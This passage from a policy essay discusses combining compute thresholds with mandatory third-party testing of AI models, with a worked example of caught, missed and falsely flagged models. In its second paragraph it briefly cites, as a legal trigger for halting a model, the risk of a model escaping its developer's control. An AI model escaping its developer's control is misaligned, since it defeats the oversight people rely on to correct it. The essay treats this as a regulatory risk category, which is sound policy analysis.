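Amodei's essay describes the most common way of combining compute thresholds with testing. Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party, and the government could block a model if the assessment found unacceptable risks. This is essentially Heim and Koessler's use of compute as an "initial filter", but with a stronger power to act on the test results.

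Anthropic's draft bill would set a much higher bar for halting a model than for requiring tests. According to Baker Botts, covered developers would have to test their models, and registered outside evaluators would regularly review them. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then go to court. A judge could halt a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

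A hypothetical example illustrates the effect on errors. Suppose developers release 1,030 models, of which 30 are hazardous. Of the 100 models above the threshold, 20 are hazardous and 80 are harmless, so the other 10 hazardous models are below it. A test flags 90% of hazardous models and 5% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Models tested | Hazardous models caught | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
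| Restrict every model above the threshold | 0 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| Test models above the threshold, restrict those that fail | 100 | 18 | 4 | 12 |
| Test every model, restrict those that fail | 1,030 | 27 | 50 | 3 |

Adding the test cuts false positives from 80 to 4. It can't find any of the 10 hazardous models below the threshold, because nobody tests them, and it wrongly clears two of those above. In general, if q is the share of hazardous models above the threshold and s is the share of hazardous models that the test recognises, then:

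share of hazardous models caught = q × s

Here that is 2/3 × 0.9, or 60%. A perfect test would raise it only to q, about 67%. To raise it further, a regulator has to lower the threshold or find another way to cover the models below it.

The third row shows why regulators might still want a filter. Testing every model leaves only three false negatives, but it takes ten times as many tests and wrongly restricts 50 harmless models, more than the hazardous ones it catches. Harmless models are so common below the threshold that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

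How well the combination works therefore depends mostly on q, and q will tend to be lower when capability comes from sources that training compute misses. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that when progress came from pretraining, regulators could track chips and energy to see which companies were scaling up, and could roughly predict the next model's abilities from its inputs. They could then prepare the right tests in advance. If more of the gains come from other sources, regulators who rely on compute will have less notice and a less complete list of models.

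Governments have some ways to reach models below the threshold, such as the Commission's power of designation. Evaluators can also download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission or knowing its training compute, as CAISI and UK AISI have done with Chinese models. Such tests can show defenders what to expect, but nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded. Anthropic devotes the second half of its framework to measures such as disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure, which would make an attack harder to carry out or easier to survive "wherever the capability originates". These protections would work even against a model unknown to regulators, but Anthropic warns that they take years to build.
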